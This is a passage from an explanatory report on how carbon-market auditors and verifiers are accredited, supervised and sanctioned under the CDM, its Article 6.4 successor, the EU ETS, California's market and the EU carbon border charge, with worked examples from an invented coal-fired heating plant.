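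Schneider and Mohr considered these thresholds far too lenient. If every wrong decision on additionality has a weight of 5, an auditor could make that mistake in 60% of its projects before its score reached 3.0. They wanted lower thresholds, published scores and a wider range of sanctions, including fines and an obligation to replace bad credits. The Board had asked in December 2009 for a procedure to make auditors liable for excess credits. By October 2010, the Board was recommending draft procedures for correcting serious deficiencies in auditors' reports, according to IISD (2010), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations.

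### Whether the oversight worked

The Board did penalize auditors, suspending three of the largest firms even though the market depended on them. Analysts told Recharge that the suspension of SGS could raise credit prices. The Board also rechecked projects after auditors had approved them, which exposed many weak claims of additionality.

But only the TÜV SÜD decision rested on unsound opinions about additionality. The other three concerned staff qualifications, records and internal procedures. Such faults matter, since a validation is worth little if no competent person carried it out. Yet SGS's remedies included revised procedures, new forms and staff briefings, and none of these would help an auditor to find out whether a developer would have built a dam without credits. The suspensions also left the developer paying the auditor, which is the most obvious source of the "undue pressure"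 that worried the Board. (Researchers later tested a different way of paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.)

The suspensions are therefore evidence that the Board could detect careless auditing, but weaker evidence that the remaining credits were sound. The 2010 ratings combine projects from before and after the suspensions, so they can't show whether auditing improved.

A project could receive too many credits even when its auditor made no mistake. HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. It has 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, according to the CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 55 Press Highlights* (2010), so destroying one tonne could earn about 11,700 credits. Where no law required factories to destroy the gas, they had little reason to do so without the credits, so the projects were clearly additional. But a factory could earn more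 credits by producing more of the gas, up to a limit of 3% of its HCFC-22 output.

A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 with a waste rate of 3% would destroy 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earn about 3.5 million credits. If it halved its waste rate, it would lose half of those credits, worth about €17.5 million at €10 each. An auditor could confirm every measurement at the higher rate and still approve credits for waste the factory didn't need to produce. In July 2010 the Board sent the crediting method back to its experts. In 2011 it lowered the limit on the waste rate eligible for credits to 1%, and the EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

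Many energy projects had the opposite problem. Their output was easy to measure, but their additionality was doubtful. *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, assessed the credits that projects could supply between 2013 and 2020. It concluded that 85% of the projects, with 73% of the potential credits, had a low likelihood of being both additional and free from overestimation, while only 2% of the projects, with 7% of the credits, had a high likelihood. HFC-23 projects did better than wind and hydropower, which did badly because income from credits was small compared with the cost of building the plant and the income from electricity.

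The study behind the 85% figure mostly rated types of project, so a wind farm that really needed the credits would share the low rating of wind farms in general. A low rating could also mean that a genuine reduction was smaller than claimed. The figure is therefore not the share of projects that were worthless. It still suggests that auditors did not reliably identify additional projects, since these projects had passed both an auditor and the Board.

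### Closure and the successor's auditors

The CDM is now closing. IETA (2025), an emissions trading industry association, reported that governments had set 30 June 2026 as the deadline for requesting credits and told the Board to cease its main operations on 31 December 2026. Governments created the CDM's successor, the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, under Article 6.4 of that agreement.

The new mechanism has kept the name "designated operational entity" and much of the accreditation system. UNFCCC's *Accreditation* page listed 18 accredited auditors in August 2026, including TÜV NORD and an Indian branch of TÜV SÜD. DNV and SGS were neither on the list nor among the applicants. An applicant pays $15,000 plus the cost of assessment, and the public has about a month to comment. None of the 28 consultations that had closed by then drew any comments. Accreditation lasts five years, compared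 with the three years the CDM Board granted in 2009.

The Supervisory Body of the CDM's successor, the Article 6.4 mechanism, published a second version of its accreditation standard in October 2025. According to its draft *Article 6.4 accreditation*, the changes included counting family relationships when judging whether an auditor is too close to a project, and requiring contracts to give the auditor full access. Auditors still contract with the project's participants, so the new rules try to control the conflict of interest but do not remove it.

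In July 2026 the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body ordered early follow-up inspections of auditors it had assessed under the older standard, with site visits to begin after 10 October. Its *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026) also requires these auditors to declare, with evidence, that they comply with the new standard. An auditor that gives false information or conceals relevant facts immediately becomes liable to lose its accreditation.

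Schneider and Mohr recommended in 2010 that the CDM rely less on investment forecasts and more on how widespread a technology already was. The CDM's successor is considering such a test for efficient cooking stoves. A draft method includes a threshold of 4.5% for the share of households that already have an equally efficient stove, which an auditor can check with a survey. The Supervisory Body sent the draft back to its experts in July 2026, asking them to justify the figure and to say whether the mechanism's rules allow it.

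## How the EU Emissions Trading System checks a plant's emissions, from 2005

A verifier in the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has an easier task than a CDM auditor had, because there is no baseline to assess. The verifier checks whether a plant has correctly reported the carbon dioxide it emitted, and detailed rules govern how the plant determines that amount.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) established the system. During the system's first two phases, from 2005 to 2012, the European Commission issued looser guidelines on monitoring, which each country applied in its own way. Two regulations adopted in 2012 replaced the guidelines with rules that bind operators and verifiers directly. Their successors are *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which covers monitoring and reporting, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)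 2018/2067* (2018), which covers verification.

An invented district heating plant can show how these rules work. It burns coal in a large boiler and uses a little gas oil, a fuel similar to diesel, to start the boiler up. For its 2026 emissions, the timetable is as follows:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before monitoring starts | The national authority grants a permit and approves the monitoring plan |
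| 1 January to 31 December 2026 | The operator monitors its emissions |
| By 31 March 2027 | The operator submits its annual report, already verified (a country may set an earlier date, but not before 28 February) |
| By 30 June 2027 | The operator explains how it will deal with any faults or recommendations left open in the verifier's report |
| By 30 September 2027 | The operator surrenders one allowance for each tonne |

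### The permit and the monitoring plan

The plant needs a greenhouse gas permit to operate. The Danish Energy Agency, for example, issues one if it is satisfied that the applicant can monitor and report its emissions.

The operator also writes a monitoring plan and sends it to the authority for approval. The plan must be detailed enough for the verifier and the authority to reproduce the calculation. For the heating plant, it lists both fuels, the coal scales and their accuracy, the laboratory that analyses the coal, the formulas, and the staff responsible for each step. The operator attaches an assessment of where errors could enter the data and evidence that its instruments are accurate enough.

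Once the authority has approved the plan, the operator needs fresh approval to add a fuel, to switch from calculating emissions to measuring them in the chimney, or to change a default value written into the plan. The authority may accept a new default value only if the operator shows that it makes the result more accurate. If the operator is unsure whether a change needs approval, it must monitor under the old and new plans in parallel and keep both sets of results. These rules give an operator little opportunity to wait for the year's figures and then pick the method that gives the lowest total.

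### Calculating the tonnes

An operator that calculates its emissions from fuel, instead of measuring them in the chimney, normally uses this formula:

Emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The net calorific value is the heat that a tonne of fuel releases when it burns, in terajoules (TJ), excluding the heat needed to evaporate the water that forms. The emission factor is the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule if all the carbon burns. The oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that does burn, so it is 1 if none remains in the ash. For the heating plant, the calculation looks like this:

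| | Coal | Gas oil |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel quantity | 40,000 t | 200 t |
| Net calorific value | 0.025 TJ/t | 0.043 TJ/t |
| Heat released | 1,000 TJ | 8.6 TJ |
| Emission factor | 95 t CO₂/TJ | 74.1 t CO₂/TJ |
| Oxidation factor | 1 | 1 |
| Emissions | 95,000 t CO₂ | 637 t CO₂ |

The plant has emitted 95,637 tonnes. At the December 2026 price of €84.28, the allowances for them would cost about €8.1 million.

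The plant weighs coal when lorries deliver it, not when the boiler burns it, so the operator has to correct for changes in the stockpile. If the plant began the year with 6,000 tonnes, received 41,500 and ended with 7,500, it burned 40,000. The size of a coal heap is hard to estimate, and the operator must include that uncertainty in its assessment if the storage area can hold at least 5% of a year's fuel.

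The calorific value and emission factor for the coal come from laboratory samples. The gas oil column uses the standard factors that the European Commission's monitoring rules list for each fuel. For this type of coal ("other bituminous"), the standard factors are 0.0258 TJ per tonne and 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. Using them would raise the coal's calculated emissions from 95,000 to 97,627 tonnes, and the operator would need another 2,627 allowances, worth about €221,000. An operator burning unusually carbon-rich coal would instead save money by using the standard factors. The rules therefore specify which plants must analyse their fuel, rather than leaving the choice to operators.

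The operator must sample coal at least once every 20,000 tonnes and at least six times a year, following a sampling plan that the authority has approved. The laboratory normally needs accreditation for the method it uses. The operator must use the results of every analysis it makes of a given property, so it can't commission twelve analyses and report only the six lowest results.

The operator has more choice over the oxidation factor. It can always use a factor of 1. If it analysed the ash and found that 1% of the carbon had not burned, it could use 0.99 and surrender 950 fewer allowances, though the authority may insist on 1.

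Some industries need a different calculation. A steelworks, for instance, can add up the carbon that enters the site in fuel and raw materials, subtract the carbon that leaves in its products, and multiply the difference by 3.664 to convert it to carbon dioxide.

### How accurate the figures must be

The rules set levels of accuracy, called tiers, for each input to the calculation. For the quantity of coal over a whole year, tier 1 allows an uncertainty of ±7.5%, tier 2 ±5%, tier 3 ±2.5% and tier 4 ±1.5%, all at 95% confidence. An annual total of 40,000 tonnes measured at tier 4 therefore implies a true figure between 39,400 and 40,600 tonnes. The margin of 600 tonnes either way corresponds to 1,425 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

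The tier for an emission factor depends on where the number comes from. Tier 1 is a standard factor from the regulation. Tier 2 is a national value, a value guaranteed by the supplier, or an estimate based on a related property such as density. Tier 3 normally means laboratory analysis.

The tier a plant must use depends mainly on its size, measured by its average verified emissions in the previous trading period. The number of plants in each size category comes from the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a dataset on the carbon market in 2024.

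| Category | Annual emissions | Plants in 2024 | Uncertainty allowed for coal quantity | Emission factor for coal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 50,000 t | 6,186 (71.1%) | ±7.5% | Tier 2 |
| B | Over 50,000 t, up to 500,000 t | 1,951 (22.4%) | ±1.5% | Tier 3 |
| C | Over 500,000 t | 567 (6.5%) | ±1.5% | Tier 3 |

The heating plant is in category B, so it starts from the same strict requirements as the largest plants, but it may be allowed to drop further below them. If an operator shows that the required tier is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive, a category C plant may drop one tier for its main fuels and a category B plant may drop two. The heating plant might be allowed an uncertainty of ±5% for its coal, whereas a large power station would have to achieve ±2.5%. Both can use a still lower tier for a transitional period if they agree on a plan to improve. The operator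 must justify the exemption again, normally every two years in category C, three in B and five in A.

The rules are less strict for minor fuels. The plant's gas oil accounts for less than 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which makes it "de minimis", so the operator may use a conservative estimate unless it can reach a tier without extra effort. Invoices and standard factors are sufficient for the gas oil.

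"Unreasonably expensive" has a precise meaning. For an instrument that measures fuel quantity, the authority calculates the annual benefit of better accuracy as:

Benefit = (current uncertainty − uncertainty allowed by the required tier) × average annual emissions from the fuel × €80

If the heating plant's scales are accurate to ±2.5% and tier 4 requires ±1.5%, the benefit of meeting the tier is 1% × 95,000 tonnes × €80 per tonne, or €76,000 a year. The operator must buy better scales unless their annual cost, with the purchase price spread over their working life, is higher than that. The same improvement would be worth €8,000 a year at a plant that emits 10,000 tonnes and €1.6 million at one that emits 2 million tonnes. Large emitters face stricter requirements mainly because the same percentage error amounts to far more tonnes at a large plant, while the equipment to reduce it doesn't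 cost proportionally more.

The formula gives the same weight to a tonne of uncertainty as to a tonne of emissions, even though an inaccurate scale could equally read too high or too low. A scale that read low all year, but within the permitted range, would still favour the operator. The European Commission separately forbids figures that are "systematically" or "knowingly" inaccurate, but a small, steady error is hard to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty.

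### The operator's own checks

Even if the scales are accurate, the annual total can be wrong because somebody copied a reading into the wrong column. The operator must therefore document every step from the first measurement to the annual total, a sequence the rules call the data flow. At the heating plant, a weighbridge produces a ticket for each lorry, software transfers the weights to a spreadsheet, a clerk adds the laboratory results and an engineer calculates the emissions.

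For each step, the operator assesses two kinds of risk. Inherent risk is the chance of a significant error if nobody checks for it. Control risk is the chance that the operator's own checks fail to prevent or correct the error in time. A spreadsheet that a clerk fills in by hand has a high inherent risk, but the control risk may be low if a colleague compares every entry with the original ticket.

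The operator then sets up control activities to match the risks. It must calibrate its instruments regularly, restrict access to its computer systems and separate conflicting duties. If it has no other safeguard, someone who did not produce a figure must confirm it. The operator must also compare the year's data with earlier years, fuel purchases with recorded consumption, and laboratory results with reference values for similar fuels. It must decide in advance, as far as possible, what would justify rejecting a reading. Otherwise, staff could discard high readings as errors and keep the low ones.

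The operator fills any remaining gaps in the data conservatively, as described earlier, and keeps its records for at least ten years.

### How the verifier works

The operator hires an accredited verifier, which must be independent of both the operator and the authority. Before accepting the job, the verifier estimates how long it will take. The contract must let the verifier charge for more time if the data turn out to be complicated or contain errors, so that a low fixed price does not force it to stop early.

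The verifier begins with a strategic analysis, reading the permit, the monitoring plan and the previous year's findings to learn what the plant does and how complex the job will be. It also checks that the plan is the latest approved version. It then carries out a risk analysis, starting from the operator's own risk assessment, which it does not have to accept. If the operator has overlooked a risk, the verifier must tell the operator.

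These two risks determine how thoroughly the verifier has to test the data. It must also consider detection risk, the chance that its own tests will miss a significant error. Auditors often express the relationship as a multiplication:

Risk of a wrong opinion = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the verifier wants to keep the risk of a wrong opinion at 5% and puts the inherent risk at 50%. If the operator's controls would miss one error in five, the verifier can accept a detection risk of 50%. If they would miss four in five, it must reduce the detection risk to 12.5%, and will need many more tests. The European Commission's verification rules refer to the same three risks but do not require the verifier to multiply them or meet a set percentage. They require it to reduce the overall risk to "an acceptable level" and leave the rest to its professional judgement.

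The verifier writes a verification plan that contains a programme of work, a plan for testing the operator's controls and a plan for sampling the data. At the heating plant, it might watch how staff transfer weighbridge readings, then pick a sample of tickets and follow each one through to the annual total. It must also test the figures themselves, which auditors call substantive testing. This includes looking for unexpected trends, recalculating results and comparing the operator's data with outside sources.

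Suppose the operator's draft report shows deliveries of 40,500 tonnes of coal, but the supplier's invoices add up to 41,500. The verifier asks for an explanation, and the operator discovers that 40 lorryloads of 25 tonnes disappeared from the spreadsheet during a software update. The draft total was therefore 2,375 tonnes of carbon dioxide too low, and allowances for those emissions would have cost about €200,000. The verifier has to consider whether the same fault could have affected other data and whether to check a larger sample.

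The verifier also visits the site to inspect the instruments, interview staff and look for sources of emissions that the plan omits, such as a second boiler. It can skip the visit at some simple plants, such as a small one that burns only natural gas and has an officially controlled meter, but the authority must approve this unless the plant has low emissions. Even at these simple plants, the verifier must visit if it is checking the plant's annual report for the first time, if it has not visited in the previous two reporting years, or if the monitoring plan has changed significantly. The heating plant does not qualify for an exemption because it stores its coal and relies on laboratory analysis.

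The operator must correct every error the verifier points out, however small. When the verifier has finished, a reviewer who took no part in the work examines the file and decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The verifier may issue its report only after this review. The authority can also ask to see the file.

### Reasonable assurance and materiality

The verifier gives reasonable assurance that the operator's report is free from material misstatement. The European Commission defines reasonable assurance as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error, excluding the measurement uncertainty that the tiers permit.

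The materiality limit is 5% of reported emissions for plants in categories A and B, and 2% for plants in category C. It applies to each misstatement and to the sum of all misstatements. The table applies these limits to the heating plant and two other invented plants, at a price of €84.28 per allowance.

| Plant | Reported emissions | Materiality level | In tonnes | Value of the allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
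| Small plant (A) | 20,000 t | 5% | 1,000 | About €84,000 |
| Heating plant (B) | 95,637 t | 5% | 4,782 | About €403,000 |
| Large power station (C) | 2,000,000 t | 2% | 40,000 | About €3.4 million |

The missing lorryloads caused an error of about 2.5% of the draft total, which was below the heating plant's limit. The same percentage error at the power station would have been material. If the heating plant's operator had refused to correct the error, the verifier could still have declared the report satisfactory, but would have had to describe the error in its own report. The authority would then have decided whether to raise the figure.

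An operator is therefore not entitled to leave out 5% of its emissions. The verifier may also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances, for example if the operator deliberately concealed it. But the verifier designs its tests to catch material errors, so smaller ones are more likely to go undetected, and €403,000 is a considerable sum for a plant of this size. The largest plants can have the largest undetected errors in tonnes, although the lower percentage for category C narrows the gap.

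### What the verifier does not decide

The operator proposes a monitoring plan, using a method within limits set by the regulation. The authority approves the plan, and the verifier checks whether the operator has followed it. If the verifier thinks a different method would give a better figure, it can recommend an improvement but can't substitute its own calculation. The operator has to respond, and the next year's verifier checks what the operator did.

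This division of labour protects the operator from a verifier with unusual views, and it stops a friendly verifier from accepting a more convenient method. It could also let a mistake by the authority go unnoticed, since everyone would be following the approved plan. The European Commission therefore requires the verifier to report any breach of the monitoring regulation it finds, even if the authority has approved the plan. For example, if the authority had overlooked that the heating plant's scales did not meet the required tier and that nobody had justified an exception, the verifier would have to report this.

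If the authority has not approved a change, the verifier must advise the operator to seek approval and must record the omission if approval does not arrive in time. If the authority has not approved the plan itself, the verifier may conclude that it cannot give an opinion with reasonable assurance.

### If a report is not satisfactory

The verifier can declare a report satisfactory only if it contains no material misstatements. Otherwise, the verifier must give one of three negative opinions: the report contains material misstatements that the operator did not correct, the verifier could not obtain enough evidence, or breaches of the permit or monitoring plan make the data too unclear to judge.

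The authority must then make its own conservative estimate of the plant's emissions. It does the same if the operator misses the reporting deadline, or if a report breaks the monitoring rules despite a verifier's approval. Under the directive, the operator can't transfer allowances to anyone else until a verifier has found its report satisfactory.

The European Commission does not prescribe a formula for the estimate. If the heating plant had no reliable record of its year-end stockpile, the authority might assume that the plant had burned all the coal it had at the start of the year and all it received, 47,500 tonnes in total. The estimate of its coal emissions would rise from 95,000 to about 112,800 tonnes, and the operator would need allowances worth another €1.5 million. Like the treatment of missing hours in the US sulphur market, such an estimate gives the operator a reason to keep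 good records.

### Surrendering the allowances

The operator must surrender 95,637 allowances by 30 September 2027 (the deadline was 30 April until 2023). For each tonne it fails to cover, it pays a penalty of €100, increased in line with consumer prices since 2013. It must still surrender the missing allowances the following year, and the authorities publish its name. An operator that was 1,000 allowances short would pay at least €100,000 on top of the allowances' cost of roughly €84,000.

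This penalty works well against operators that report correctly but surrender too few allowances, because the registry shows the shortfall at once. It is less effective against false reports. In a 2015 ruling on the German sugar producer Nordzucker, the EU's Court of Justice held that the automatic penalty does not apply to an operator that has surrendered enough allowances for its verified emissions, even if the authority later finds that the verified figure was too low. National penalties apply instead, and these vary by country. According to the European Commission, imprisonment was possible in eight of the participating countries in 2024.

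## Accreditation and impartiality rules for EU verifiers, from 2012

Operators in the EU system choose and pay their own verifiers, yet much depends on those verifiers' competence and honesty. The EU has kept this arrangement and tries to limit its effects by controlling who may act as a verifier.

The common rules began with Regulation 600/2012, which applied to emissions from 1 January 2013. Its opening chapter, *General Provisions*, lists accreditation, supervision, recognition of verifiers across borders, and peer evaluation of accreditation bodies. The European Commission replaced it from 2019 with Regulation 2018/2067, which keeps these elements.

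### Who checks the verifiers

Each country appoints one national accreditation body, such as DANAK in Denmark. The body may not sell verification or consultancy, or own shares in a verifier. Its work must also be clearly separate from the emissions regulator's. A country that finds it uneconomic to run its own body can use another country's.

Accreditation covers particular industries, which the regulation sorts into 16 groups of activities. A firm accredited only for group 1a can verify plants that burn standard commercial fuels, and small or medium-sized plants that burn natural gas. It cannot verify the coal-fired heating plant in the previous section, which is in group 1b.

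An applicant first submits its procedures, its criteria for judging staff and its records on impartiality. Assessors then visit its office and read a representative sample of its verification files. They also watch some of its staff carry out verifications, which accreditors call witnessing. If they find faults, the applicant must correct them, and the accreditation body may return to check whether the corrections work.

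The certificate is valid for at most five years. The accreditation body repeats the office visit and the witnessing every year, starting within 12 months of issuing the certificate. It reassesses the whole firm before the certificate expires and can order an extra assessment at any time.

European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the association of these national bodies, organises peer evaluations, in which experts from other accreditation bodies examine each member's work, and must publish the results. Every country has to accept verifiers accredited by a body that has passed, so a lax accreditation body in one country could damage the system in all of them. EA's *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2022) includes a binding annex on how witnessing and file reviews should cover a verifier's different industries.

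### How accreditors and regulators share findings

An accreditation body sees how a verifier works, while the emissions authority sees the reports that the verifier has approved. The European Commission requires them to exchange this information every year:

| Deadline | Who informs whom | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Verifier to accreditation body | Time and place of planned verifications, and names of the team |
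| 31 December | Accreditation body to authority | Planned surveillance, including the dates of witnessed audits |
| 1 June | Accreditation body to authority | Results of surveillance, complaints and action taken |
| At least once a year | Authority to accreditation body | Errors by verifiers that the authority found in reports, inspections or files |

Suppose the heating plant's verifier had overlooked the 40 missing lorryloads of coal because it never compared deliveries with invoices, and the authority discovered this later. The authority would have to tell the accreditation body, which must treat evidence that a verifier broke the rules as a formal complaint. The accreditation body would then have three months to act and reply.

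### Article 43, clause by clause

Article 43 of the 2018 regulation sets the impartiality rules. Clause 1 forbids a verifier to be an operator, own one or be owned by one, and bans any other relationship that could affect its independence. The ban covers every part of the same legal entity. The verifier must also be independent of bodies that trade allowances, since such bodies could profit from knowing or influencing the figures. The matching chapter of the 2012 regulation, *Requirements for Verifiers*, had almost the same wording.

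Clause 2 requires the verifier to organise itself in a way that protects its objectivity, and refers to an international standard for the details.

Clause 3 bars the verifier from any job that creates a conflict of interest or an unacceptable risk to its impartiality. It gives two examples. A firm may not verify an operator's emissions if it helped to develop the operator's monitoring process, for instance by writing the monitoring plan or drafting the report. It also may not verify them if it provides technical help with the system that records the emissions. In either case the firm would be checking its own work, and might lose consulting fees by criticising it.

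Clause 4 covers indirect links, such as when an operator hires a consultancy to write its plan and then hires that consultancy's sister company as verifier. The clause treats the verifier as compromised if the two firms share owners, managers, staff or finances, or if one pays the other for referring clients.

Under Clause 5, the verifier may outsource some of the work, but it must itself sign the contract with the operator, carry out the independent review and issue the report. Hiring freelance auditors does not count as outsourcing if the verifier takes full responsibility for them and they declare in writing that they have no conflict of interest.

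Clause 6 requires a permanent process for protecting impartiality, covering the firm, its staff, its contractors and any linked organisations. Clause 6a, added in 2020, requires a verifier that returns to the same client to consider the risk this creates and reduce it.

The last two clauses require lead auditors, who are in charge of verification teams, to rotate. Under clause 7, a lead auditor who has carried out six annual verifications for an airline or other aircraft operator must take a three-year break from that client. The Commission added clause 8 to the 2018 regulation in 2020 to cover industrial plants. It requires a three-year break after five consecutive years at a plant. Only verifications that began after 1 January 2021 count, so someone who led the heating plant's verification every year from 2021 to 2025 had to stop in 2026 and can return in 2029.

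Both clauses bind the individual and not the firm, so the firm can keep a client indefinitely by having a colleague take over as lead auditor. The new lead auditor is less familiar with the plant's managers, but the firm would still lose the same fees if the client left. Clause 8 also seems to let a lead auditor restart the count by missing one year, because it refers to five consecutive years.

### Sanctions and the price of leniency

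An accreditation body may suspend a verifier that breaks the rules, withdraw its accreditation or reduce the range of industries it covers. For serious or repeated breaches, the body must suspend the verifier or reduce its range. It must withdraw accreditation if the verifier does not correct the faults that led to a suspension, if a court convicts a senior manager or a member of the verification staff of fraud, or if the verifier deliberately gives false information or conceals information. Each decision takes effect as soon as the verifier receives notice, though it can appeal. The article does not provide for fines.

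The regulation requires national accreditation bodies to list these sanctions in public databases, but it does not require an EU-wide total, so the rules do not provide a figure for how often accreditation bodies suspend verifiers. A low total could mean either that verifiers behave well or that surveillance is weak.

Sanctions matter because they can make leniency unprofitable for a verifier. A hypothetical verifier has 50 clients that each pay €10,000 a year. If it approves one doubtful report, it keeps a client worth €10,000, but if it loses its accreditation for a year, it loses €500,000. Leniency therefore pays only if the chance of losing accreditation is below 2%.

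A temporary suspension is a much weaker deterrent than withdrawal. A 12-week suspension, like that of SGS under the Clean Development Mechanism, would cost the firm about €115,000 if its income were spread evenly over the year. Leniency would then remain profitable unless the chance of suspension reached almost 9%. A firm with only five clients would have less to lose, so it would be deterred only if it expected at least a 20% chance of withdrawal. Article 43 does not limit the share of a verifier's income that may come from one client.

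The accreditation body can influence these odds only by finding bad work. If it reads five of the firm's 50 files, it has a 10% chance of picking the doubtful one. Its assessors would then have to recognise the problem at least one time in five to reach the 2% threshold, and nearly nine times in ten to reach the threshold for a 12-week suspension. The calculation leaves out damage to the firm's reputation and the chance that the emissions authority will discover the error first, both of which strengthen the deterrent.

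### California's stricter rotation

In California's own emissions market, the regulator itself, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), accredits both firms and individual verifiers and then oversees their performance (CARB, *Mandatory GHG Reporting*). A firm needs at least two lead verifiers and five full-time employees, according to a CARB (2026) order that applies the same conditions under the state's separate fuel standard.

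As of September 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Verification of Emissions Data Reports* barred a company from using the same verification firm or individual verifier for more than six consecutive years. The company then had to wait three years before rehiring either. Some other audits of the same site also counted towards the six years, and a change of owner did not restart the count. California amended its reporting rule from 1 September 2026, and Trinity Consultants' *CARB MRR and Cap and Invest Amendments* (2026) reports that changes to verification apply first to 2026 data.

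In its guidance on the fuel standard, which has a similar limit, CARB (2025) explains that long business relationships can create conflicts of interest and make verifiers complacent, and that a new firm looks at the data afresh. Rotation also gives verifiers less reason to be lenient, because a verifier in its sixth year will lose the client whatever it decides. But the new firm does not know the plant. California partly deals with this by requiring a full verification whenever a company changes its verifier, while a company that keeps its verifier can have a lighter check in some years.

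California also screens for conflicts of interest with each client. CARB's *Verification Body Conflict of Interest* form (2019) requires the verifier to disclose whether it has shared managers or directors with the company in the previous five years, and whether either has employed the other's senior managers. The verifier then rates its own risk of conflict as high, medium or low. The EU rules leave this judgement to the verifier's internal process, which the accreditation body inspects later.

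California's approach is older than its emissions market. The California Climate Action Registry (2005), a voluntary scheme, already limited verifiers to six consecutive years with a client and examined conflicts of interest case by case. A verifier could start work if the registry considered the risk low. If the registry found a substantial risk, the verifier had to give up the contract, appeal, or agree on measures to reduce the risk.

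### Verifiers for the carbon border charge

The EU has extended its model to the verifiers who check foreign factories' emissions for the carbon border adjustment mechanism. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) has set the conditions for these verifiers since 1 January 2026.

A firm from outside the EU can apply to any national accreditation body that offers the service. If the body lacks the capacity to process the application, it must explain why and list others that may be able to help. Verifiers already accredited for the emissions trading system can apply to extend their accreditation to the corresponding goods. The bans on ownership links and consulting, the annual surveillance and the sanctions closely follow the rules for plants in the EU:

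| | EU plants | Carbon border charge | California (September 2024 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accredits | National accreditation body | National accreditation body in the EU | The emissions regulator |
| Rotation of the lead auditor | Three-year break after five consecutive years | Three-year break after five verifications in a row | Three-year break after six years |
| Rotation of the firm | None | None | Three-year break after six years |
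| Who first assesses a conflict | The verifier | The verifier | The verifier, on a form for the regulator |

The verifier has more responsibility abroad. No EU authority approves a foreign factory's monitoring plan in advance, so the verifier must judge the plan as well as the report. Yet the accreditation body can do its annual check of the verifier's office virtually, whereas the rules for EU plants require a visit. It must still witness the verifier's staff at work, which may be expensive if the factories are on another continent.

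### Competent procedure and correct opinions

The argument for the EU's design is that the system covers about 8,700 plants, and few governments have enough inspectors who understand refineries, cement kilns and steelworks. Private firms can supply that expertise across borders, and operators pay for it. Each verifier could also lose its accreditation, which gives it a reason to refuse a client's improper requests. The annual exchange of information improves on accreditation alone, because errors found in actual reports can affect a verifier's right to work.

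The main objection is that accreditation tests whether a verifier is competent and follows proper procedures, not whether a particular opinion is true. An assessor who reads a file can see that the verifier sampled the weighbridge tickets and that a reviewer signed the report, but the assessor does not weigh the coal. If the operator gave the verifier convincing false tickets, the file could look perfect.

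Another weakness of witnessing is that the verifier's staff know an assessor is watching and may work more carefully that day, much as pollution in some American cities fell on days when the monitors were running. A witnessed audit is good evidence that the staff can do the job, but weaker evidence that they do it when they are alone with a client. An accreditor of AI auditors would have the same problem if it only watched them work.

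Having someone else repeat the verification is a more direct test. In California, if CARB finds a significant error in a report under the fuel standard, it can set aside the verifier's opinion and require the company to hire a second firm to recheck the data. The EU instead relies on the emissions authority to review reports, inspect plants and ask for the verifier's files. A false opinion supported by a tidy file is therefore likely to be discovered only if the authority looks beyond the file or someone complains.

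## What two decades of EU compliance data show

An installation, as EU law calls a regulated plant, complies with the emissions trading system if it surrenders one allowance for each tonne of emissions in its verified report. A compliance rate therefore measures whether operators surrendered allowances for the emissions they reported, not whether the reports were accurate.

By the official count, 98.8% of installations have complied since 2006, according to the journal article *Policing carbon markets* (Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans, 2025), which compares up to 31 national regulators enforcing the same law. A 2023 draft by the same authors, under the same title, covers 2005 to 2020 and explains the methods at greater length.

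The three researchers worked mainly from the EU's public transaction log, which lists each installation's verified emissions, surrendered allowances and compliance code for every year. They added the enforcement figures that countries send to the European Commission, asked regulators for missing data, and interviewed 11 of them.

The rate depends on what counts as a failure:

| Definition | Installations failing per year, excluding 2005 |
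|---|---|
| Official code: too few allowances surrendered | 1.2% on average |
| Official code, plus verified reports that missed the deadline | About twice as many in most years |
| Legal definition, applied to the raw data | 4% on average |

The legal definition of compliance is stricter because surplus allowances surrendered in one year do not count towards the next. Suppose a plant emits 100 tonnes a year and surrenders 110 allowances in the first year and 90 in the second. It has covered its total emissions but is legally ten allowances short in the second year. Regulators often overlooked such shortfalls, and they also accepted late allowances without updating the public record. In 2005, when several national registries were not ready, the official failure rate was 22%.

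### A verified report that proved wrong

An operator can comply even when its reported emissions total is wrong. The sugar producer Nordzucker filed a verifier-approved report on its 2005 emissions and surrendered enough allowances to match. After the deadline, the German authority checked the report, concluded that the total was too low and fined the company for the missing allowances. Nordzucker challenged the fine in court, and the German judges referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

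The Court ruled out the automatic penalty because the directive bases the number of allowances due on the verified report, so Nordzucker had surrendered what it owed at the time. If the heating plant's verifier had missed the 40 lorryloads of coal, the operator would also not have owed the automatic €100 a tonne on the 2,375 tonnes it left out.

Authorities elsewhere also corrected verified totals after the deadline, and until 2012 the transaction log had special codes for these corrections. Calel and colleagues' yearly counts add up to 577 corrections, under 1% of all results, and authorities classed 494 of them as compliant. The codes don't show whether a correction raised or lowered the total, and they leave out errors that nobody found.

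### Fines due and fines collected

The law set a fine of €40 per missing allowance until 2007 and €100 from 2008. Calel and colleagues apply those rates to the official shortfalls after 2005 and calculate that operators should have paid €13 billion. Regulators appear to have collected €2.1 billion, or about 16%. The draft gives the same figures and adds that the sum due would be €34 billion with 2005 included and as much as €92 billion under the legal definition. A tonne that stays missing for several years incurs a new fine each year, which raises all these totals.

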